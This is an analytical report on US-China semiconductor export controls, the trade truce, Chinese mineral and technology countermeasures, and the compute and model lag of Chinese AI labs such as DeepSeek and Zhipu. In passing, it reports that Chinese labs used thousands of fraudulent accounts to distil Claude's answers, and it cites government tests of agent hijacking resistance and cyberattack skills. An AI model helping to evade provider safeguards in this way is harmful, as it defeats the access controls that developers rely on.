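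The shortage that stopped production of these cars came from the export ban China imposed after the Dutch intervention, not from the 50% rule itself. China began granting exemptions for civilian customers in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant in a dispute over payment, so the supply problems outlasted the government measures. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

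### The truce and its first expiry

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the 50% rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), and lowered some of its tariffs. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. The 50% rule had been in force for six weeks, whereas China mainly gave up a threat, because most of its new controls were not due to start until November and December.

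Neither set of measures resumed when the year ended. On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported. BIS put this into effect on 9 November with its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). China extended its own suspension to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Several other Chinese measures were never part of the truce or have their own dates.

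| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US 50% rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and graphite | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 measures against two groups of 11 and 16 US entities | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
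| China's licence requirement for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but China gave no details or timetable, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Chinese account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. The leaders' next chance to extend the truce is the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they do not extend it, the 50% rule and the suspended Chinese controls will take effect after 10 January.

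### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's mineral controls work because China dominates refining, even where other countries have the ore. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining, and more than half of its germanium. Chip factories need only small quantities of most of these materials, but often have no good substitute.

| Material | Uses in chips, chipmaking and data centres |
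|---|---|
| Gallium | Radio chips, efficient power chips, and lasers for optical links |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, and fast chips that send and receive its signals |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets that stay strong when hot, for motors in factory equipment |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines |
| Erbium | Amplifiers for signals in long optical fibres |

China has required licences for gallium and germanium exports to any country since August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That general ban is now suspended, and People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the current dates. The separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force, according to Global Times'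 *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The ban did limited damage while it was in force. It applied only to the United States, and most chip factories are in Asia. Traders also got around it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported more antimony oxide, much of it apparently Chinese, from Thailand and Mexico in about five months than in the previous three years combined. Before the ban, the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its annual output.

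The rare earth controls are more powerful because they apply to every country, including those where ASML and Tokyo Electron build their machines. Officials can also apply pressure by approving licences slowly, without announcing a ban. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, weeks after China started requiring licences.

### China's lists and its law against foreign sanctions

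China has built its own versions of the American blacklists. Its "unreliable entity list" can stop a foreign company from trading with China and investing there, as it did to 11 US entities in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). In October 2025 China added TechInsights, which had found TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips, and barred Chinese companies from giving it information. A separate export control list bars named companies from receiving Chinese dual-use goods. China put 16 US entities on that list in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

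China kept using these lists during the truce. The Pentagon updated its Section 1260H list in June 2026, and the updated list had 188 entities (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). Two weeks later, China banned dual-use exports to ten US entities, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to rebuild American production of rare earth magnets. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also forbids people in other countries from transferring Chinese goods to them. The suspensions China announced in November did not cover these ten entities.

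The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 puts pressure on companies that obey American rules. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies or citizens, and lets the injured party sue violators in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the assets of people and organisations on a countermeasures list. In August 2026 it added six US entities to such a list and introduced new export controls on drones in response to American restrictions on Chinese communications equipment, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Partly because of this law, foreign chip suppliers that stop serving a Chinese customer usually say as little as possible about why.

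### Registration of AI technology exports

On 16 October 2026 China extended its controls from materials to AI know-how. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the others in medicine and solar power. Until the new catalogue takes effect, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) requires anyone exporting these technologies to register the transfer first. The requirement covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and changes of ownership that put a technology under foreign control, such as a foreign company's purchase of a Chinese AI start-up that has one of these technologies.

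China's draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and require a licence for another 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the ban would include core technology from AI models trained on sensitive national data. The draft also covers design methods for AI chips with stacked or side-by-side dies.

Most ordinary AI business would remain unrestricted. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that foreigners could still use restricted models through apps or paid online access, and that the rules would not apply to technology that was already public. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export. The ministry promised near-automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source, for Chinese-owned data centres abroad and for sending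 chip designs to foreign factories. These exceptions protect Chinese companies that depend on foreign chips. The ministry said the revision did not target any country, but registration will show officials which foreign companies rely on Chinese AI technology.

### Nine months without a new Chinese listing

On 14 July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that he accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already listed.

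Kessler's answer would be stronger if the 50% rule were in force. At its earlier pace of one round of additions every 35 days, BIS would have made about eight rounds between October and July. With both the additions and the ownership rule on hold, a company already on the list could move its purchases to a new subsidiary, and the only public measure BIS had to stop it was to name the subsidiary. BIS can still send suppliers confidential letters, as it did over Hua Hong in April. The seven companies it listed in the Megaspeed case in November were all in Southeast Asia.

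### Has China's pressure limited American controls?

Taken together, several US decisions are fairly strong evidence that China's countermeasures have led the United States to ease or delay its controls, though any one of them could have another explanation. In late May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare earth exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked that month's reversal on Nvidia's H20 to rare earth magnets. The United States then suspended the 50% rule as part of the Busan truce and, according to Reuters' sources, held back the listings of DeepSeek and CXMT to avoid raising tensions.

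The limit applies mainly to new measures against companies in China. The truce did not reopen sales of EUV machines or restore Huawei's access to TSMC. BIS put its remote access rule into force on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but a week later it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. Beijing evidently did not think the rule justified ending the truce, at least before the next round of talks.

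Supporters of the truce argue that it gives the United States time to find other suppliers. Bessent told the *Financial Times* in the autumn of 2025 that China could use rare earths as leverage for only another 12 to 24 months. The Defense Department had agreed in July to become MP Materials' largest shareholder and to guarantee it a minimum price. But the truce lasts only 14 months even with the extension, and the company's large new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. Korea Zinc plans to start production in 2029 at a smelter in Tennessee that would supply gallium and germanium.

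China gains time too. It can keep buying older chipmaking machines while its own toolmakers improve, and CXMT can develop its memory chips without being on the Entity List. In the meantime, Beijing decides how many rare earths the United States receives. Shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, which makes it hard for American companies to build up stocks before January.

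## DeepSeek, Zhipu and the computing power of Chinese AI labs

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou that trains large language models and publishes their weights. The US government has reportedly kept it off the Entity List, though BIS has listed other Chinese AI developers. The 2022 chip limits apply to all Chinese AI labs, whether or not they are listed. These labs have far less computing power than their American rivals, but their best models have usually been only months behind.

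### Two developers on the Entity List

SenseTime, a facial recognition company founded in Hong Kong in 2014, was among the AI companies that BIS listed in October 2019 over the repression in Xinjiang. It told investors that the listing covered only its Beijing subsidiary. The rest of the group could keep buying American goods, as Inspur's server business later did.

In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from trading SenseTime's securities just as the company was going public. SenseTime withdrew its share offer, relaunched it without American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, but much of that decline came from Chinese cities spending less on its camera systems. It then moved into generative AI, which provided nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2024.

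Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. BIS added the company to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. BIS had listed SenseTime because its products were used against a minority, but it objected to Zhipu's development of advanced AI itself. Zhipu said the decision had no basis in fact.

The listing meant that Zhipu needed a licence for the H20, which unlisted labs could buy freely for another three months. The H200 licences of 2026 exclude it even as a remote user. But Zhipu could still raise money. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing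 centre. In September it raised about another $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the reduced-performance chips Nvidia made for China, and valued their use at $2 per chip-hour.

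| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The main stage would take 2,048 chips about 54 days. The arithmetic is plausible, but the total covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design and data. The total also omits salaries and counts the chips at an assumed rental price. Buying the cluster would have cost about $60 million, at around $30,000 per chip including its share of the server. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to some 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though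 DeepSeek has never confirmed this.

The $5.576 million covers one training run, so comparing it with another training run is fairer than comparing it with the billions that American labs spend in a year, as many news reports have done. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, about 11 times the GPU hours that V3 took.

### How V3 saved computing

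Nearly all of that difference comes from a design called mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, or 5.5%. Most of V3's parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. In most layers, a small router picks the eight of 256 experts that best suit each token, and one further expert handles every token. Meta's model used 11 times as many parameters per token and was trained on slightly more text, so the two companies got about the same amount of useful arithmetic out of each chip-hour.

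The design requires chips to exchange a lot of data, which is a bigger drawback on slow connections. All 671 billion parameters have to be held in memory, so DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers, and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold the experts assigned to it. By DeepSeek's account, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data between servers as calculating.

DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. Each copy of a token crosses the slow network between servers once, then spreads over the faster links inside the receiving server. An H800 could send about 160 gigabytes per second over the inner links and 50 over the network, so a server could pass on about 3.2 copies of a token in the time it took one to arrive. Four servers could therefore handle about 13 experts per token with no extra delay, and V3 uses only eight.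 DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data and ran two streams of work at once, so that one could calculate while the other was in transit.

The export rules did not restrict the network between servers, so American labs with H100s face that slower bottleneck too. The rules' clearest effect on V3 was that DeepSeek avoided a common training technique, splitting individual layers across chips. Its engineers explained in a 2025 paper on the hardware that the H800's links between chips in the same server were too slow for it.

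### DeepSeek since V3

DeepSeek's next major model took much longer than outsiders expected. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to run the model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026.

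The type of chip used to train V4 is disputed. In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from sale to China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how DeepSeek got them, and the US government has published no evidence. In June 2025, another official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain chips.

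American AI companies have also accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, which means using a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1%, to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax.

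DeepSeek now openly relies on Huawei to run its models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a more recent model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Other Chinese companies can now use that software instead of adapting programs written for Nvidia chips. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* adds that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips, according to two people familiar with the matter.

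### Training on Chinese chips

Weaker chips can run a model more easily than they can train one. An operator running a model can split users among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. In training, the chips depend on each other's results, so one faulty chip or a bug in the communication software can stop thousands of them. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, found in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at making chips that run models but were struggling with training.

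The best-documented large training runs on Chinese chips are Huawei's own. In April 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, that took about three times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek's V3. A month later they reported training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 6,000 Ascends, at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Ascend chips can therefore train a large model when Huawei itself does the training. But TSMC had probably made many of those chips' dies, so the runs are weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

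Zhipu provides some evidence from outside Huawei that Ascend chips can be used to train AI models. In January 2026, it said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists GLM-Image among five models trained on local hardware, but it is much smaller than Zhipu's language models. The evidence is weaker for GLM-5.2, the language model Zhipu released in June 2026. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes it as powered by Huawei silicon, which could refer to training, running the finished model or both.

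Zhipu has bought Chinese hardware on a large scale. It added more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026), and TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported in July that it had finished a site with a capacity of about a gigawatt. If each chip there draws about 1.5 kilowatts, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix, a gigawatt would power nearly 700,000 of them, not much less than Huawei's entire 2025 output. Fifty thousand chips would draw about 73 megawatts, so the gigawatt is probably the load the site could eventually support.

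In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Fitting such a large model onto the cluster and adjusting all of its parameters is a technical achievement. But post-training can be a tiny part of the work of training a model, and it took only 0.2% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek's V3. Running at 30% of their theoretical speed, 1,000 910Cs would need more than five months for the main training of V3, which is a much smaller model.

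DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its V5 model in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If V5 arrives on time and performs near the frontier, it will be the first strong evidence that a leading Chinese lab can do without Nvidia. DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 is a reason for caution.

### How much computing power China has

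Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 10%, depending largely on what they include. All come from Epoch AI, which converts each chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with an H100's.

| What Epoch AI counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips have ended up since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% |
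| Who owned the main AI chips at the end of 2025, from sales | Not given as a national total | Just over 5% |

The first row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, includes chips that China makes itself. The second covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by companies in mainland China, but excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share from 5% to nearly 8%, close to the customs estimate.

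Neither row's figure for Chinese labs includes chips they rent abroad, which count towards Malaysia or whichever company owns them. Converting by peak speed also undervalues the H20, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, because that chip's strength is its memory. Both problems understate Chinese labs' computing power, but not by enough to reverse a ratio of about seven to one.

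The gap is also large between individual data centres. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

### How far behind the models are

To express a gap between models in months, analysts look for the date on which American models reached the level that a Chinese model has just reached. The result depends on the tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

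chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The two sets of results differ because they rest on different benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public test of graduate-level science, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and CAISI had chosen its set before seeing the scores. CAISI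 is also part of the department that enforces the export controls, but other evaluators have found similar gaps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills alone in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
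| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's own data, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking skills only | 4 to 7 |

In July 2026, the Beijing lab Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That ranking comes from Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought China had caught up in frontier AI.

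A week later a joint British and American test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, while those models got to step 28.5. It never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, while those models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 probably narrowed the gap in some kinds of coding, but the claim that the gap closed altogether depends on leaving out the tests where it did badly.

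Measuring the lag in months can also mislead because labs release models at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that if a Chinese model scores between two American ones, the gap depends on which one the analyst compares it with. Fitting a smooth line through the American scores avoids that choice. For models released in the first half of 2026, the best-supported estimate of the lag is four to eight months.

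### Why a sevenfold gap can mean a lag of months

Part of the answer is arithmetic. American computing power and methods both improve so quickly that the leaders themselves had far less to work with a year ago. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing behind the largest training runs grew four to five times a year, while better methods cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third. Together these make a lab's effective computing grow about 13 times a year. For a lab that knows the same methods as the leader but has a seventh of the computing:

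lag in months = 12 × log 7 / log 13 ≈ 9

The calculation is crude because it applies a national ratio to individual labs and assumes that the growth rates have held. It still suggests that a sevenfold gap should produce a lag of roughly seven or eight months. By the same formula, an 18-month lag would require a gap of nearly fifty to one.

National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual labs. Epoch AI finds that organizations other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese firms have fewer paying customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their chips for training.

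Chinese labs have also had outside help from published research and from American models, which they can learn from by distillation. This saves much of the work of creating good training data. By November 2026, American companies had made distillation harder, and Zhipu missed the planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly for that reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

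Rented computing abroad has been at least as important for some models. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot would expect the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all such access under the American rule of 19 November. The rule could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for almost two years by the date of the rule, so the listing had evidently not ended its use of American chips.

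Most comparisons include only publicly available models, and American labs have not released some of their best ones. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 included one of these, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench. The best public Anthropic model in the comparison scored 61%, and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. The gap between American and Chinese labs is therefore larger than the gap between their public models, unless Chinese labs are holding back equally strong models.

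Most of these explanations describe conditions that can change. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the combined pressure on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be near the top of the present range.

### Did scarcity make Chinese labs efficient?

Many commentators concluded from V3 that the controls had backfired, because a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to find methods that needed less computing power. The best recent example of engineers responding to a shortage is M4, which the Shanghai lab MiniMax released in December 2026. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that limited computing power had led the team to redesign the whole system, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in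 the state-run *Global Times*. M4 uses only about 0.2% of the earlier text in certain calculations, and Yan put the overall gain in efficiency at 55 times within two months.

But Yan and Liang have both described the scarcity that supposedly helped them as a handicap. Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100, citing a lack of computing power, and Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

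The history of the techniques doesn't fit the claim well either. Google researchers published the modern form of mixture of experts in 2017, five years before the chip controls, when Google had as much computing power as any company in the world. American labs also have strong reasons to save computing power, because they can use what they save on one training run for a larger one or for more customers.

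CAISI compared the price of using V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability that scored 749 points to V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with prices ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. If scarcity had given Chinese labs a special advantage, their models should be much cheaper than this. Even V4 Pro's modest price advantage may reflect thinner profit margins as much as better engineering, since CAISI did not compare the labs' costs.

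The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for first, such as working around the H800's slow links. There is little evidence that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient overall, and none that the savings made up for the missing chips. SenseTime had been on the Entity List for more than five years when DeepSeek released V3, and nobody credits its listing with a similar breakthrough.

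### Chinese models in American companies

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models. Besides bringing publicity, this helps a lab that is short of chips, because whoever downloads a model supplies the computing power to run it. An American company can run GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips that Zhipu is not allowed to buy, as CAISI did for its tests with H200s, B200s and B300s. But Zhipu earns nothing directly from such use.

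On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how widely American companies use Chinese AI models. According to a summary by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the job. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive had said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built one of its coding models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

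The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

The risk depends on how a company uses the model. Typing into DeepSeek's own app sends data to China. A company can avoid this by running downloaded weights on its own servers, but the model could still have hidden flaws or biases from training. CAISI found that no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent on emails and documents. The model held out longer against new attacks than other open models, though not as long as closed American ones. It also answered more questions about dangerous biology than American models did, which matters for misuse by others but hardly for a company that wants to automate its customer service.

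A ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work would resemble the 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment but would be harder to enforce. Officials can identify a router by its maker's label and serial number, but anyone can copy, retrain and rename a model file. Cursor's customers learned that it used Kimi only after a developer noticed the model's name in the software's traffic.

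## What studies of many sanctioned firms have measured

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in the first full year after it lost TSMC, while SMIC has reported record revenue since BIS put it on the Entity List. Neither case shows what a listing usually does to a firm, or what it costs the American companies that supplied it. Economists have tried to find out by comparing many firms at once, mostly with a method called difference-in-differences:

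estimated effect = change in affected firms − change in comparison firms

If sales fall by 5% at the affected firms and rise by 3% at similar unaffected ones, the estimated effect of the controls is a loss of 8 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if sales in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the controls.

### What American suppliers lost

The most detailed evidence on American companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study first circulated as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. The study used a commercial database of business relationships, compiled from company filings and news reports, to find American suppliers of Chinese firms added to the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists. Its share price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings from 2010 to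 2022. For the other results, it compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

| Outcome for American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price within 20 days | −2.5% |
| Market value | −$857 million on average, −$130 billion in total |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
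| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital investment | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | 50 to 75% more |
| New Chinese customers | 60 to 68% fewer |

Suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared these firms would resell the goods or be listed themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Banks also lent the suppliers less in fixed-term loans, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods, though existing credit lines did not shrink.

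The $130 billion is a loss of share value, not of sales. An average loss of $857 million, or 2.5%, implies that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies dominate the total. If their shares fell by less than 2.5%, the total is too high. A small supplier can also lose far more than the average percentage. Acacia, a ZTE supplier, lost more than a third of its value in one day when BIS banned sales to ZTE.

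For the revenue and employment figures, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a supplier's shares reacted more strongly to a later listing of a Chinese customer than to its first. This choice is questionable because it favours cases in which the first listing did the most damage, though they report similar but less precise results without it. The company accounts they used end in 2022, so the study provides almost no evidence on the AI chip rules or on losses such as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20.

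By contrast, Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues found no evidence in trade statistics of the effect they had expected from export controls. They compared changes in US exports to China and to other countries, product by product, from 2017 to 2021. Licences could explain part of the difference. A supplier's shares can fall on the news of a listing even if BIS later lets the supplier keep selling, and BIS approved more than $100 billion in sales to Huawei and SMIC within about six months.

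*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses a model to estimate that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. No such break has happened, and ITIF, the think tank that published the model, wants to keep chip controls to a minimum.

### What listed firms lost

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, compared the accounts of 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with those of unlisted firms in the same industries from 2012 to 2024 (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*). They estimate that, on average over five years, a listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. They found no significant effect on profit or solvency.

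The 58% is a revenue gap between listed and unlisted firms, not necessarily a fall in listed firms' own revenue. If unlisted firms' revenue grew by 50% over the period, a listed firm's revenue would have fallen by 37%. The estimates also imply that revenue per employee, a crude measure of productivity, fell by 37% relative to unlisted firms, because listed firms lost sales faster than they cut staff.

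These results look much worse than Huawei's or SMIC's because the firms studied are much smaller. Before they were listed, they averaged about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) in revenue and about 640 employees. Including a single company of Huawei's size would have raised the average revenue about ninefold. Mid-sized firms have less money to spend on finding substitutes, and Beijing has less reason to rescue them.

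Albertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why a control on purchases reduces sales so much. Listed firms may make worse products without American parts, be unable to fill orders, or lose customers who consider them a risk. They cannot separate these explanations with their data.

The sample has two biases that work in opposite directions. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had published enough accounts, including at least three years' worth after being listed. Firms that went bankrupt or stopped reporting soon after being listed are missing, so the finding on solvency is weak evidence of how many firms a listing puts out of business. On the other hand, a firm that moves its business to a new, unlisted subsidiary can appear to shrink even if the group as a whole has not. The study could not track such moves, which Kharon has described at several Chinese technology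 companies.

The estimated loss of revenue grows from 35% in the first year after listing to 82% in the fifth. This could be because firms used up their stockpiled supplies, but only firms listed before 2020 have accounts for all five years, so the increase may partly reflect which firms BIS listed first.

### Replacing American suppliers

Listed Chinese firms found new suppliers more easily than American suppliers found new customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the number of suppliers per listed firm did not change significantly, because new Chinese suppliers replaced American ones. Foreign companies that already supplied a listed firm also earned more after the listing, especially those in countries allied with the United States. ASML's sales to China, for example, grew before the Dutch controls.

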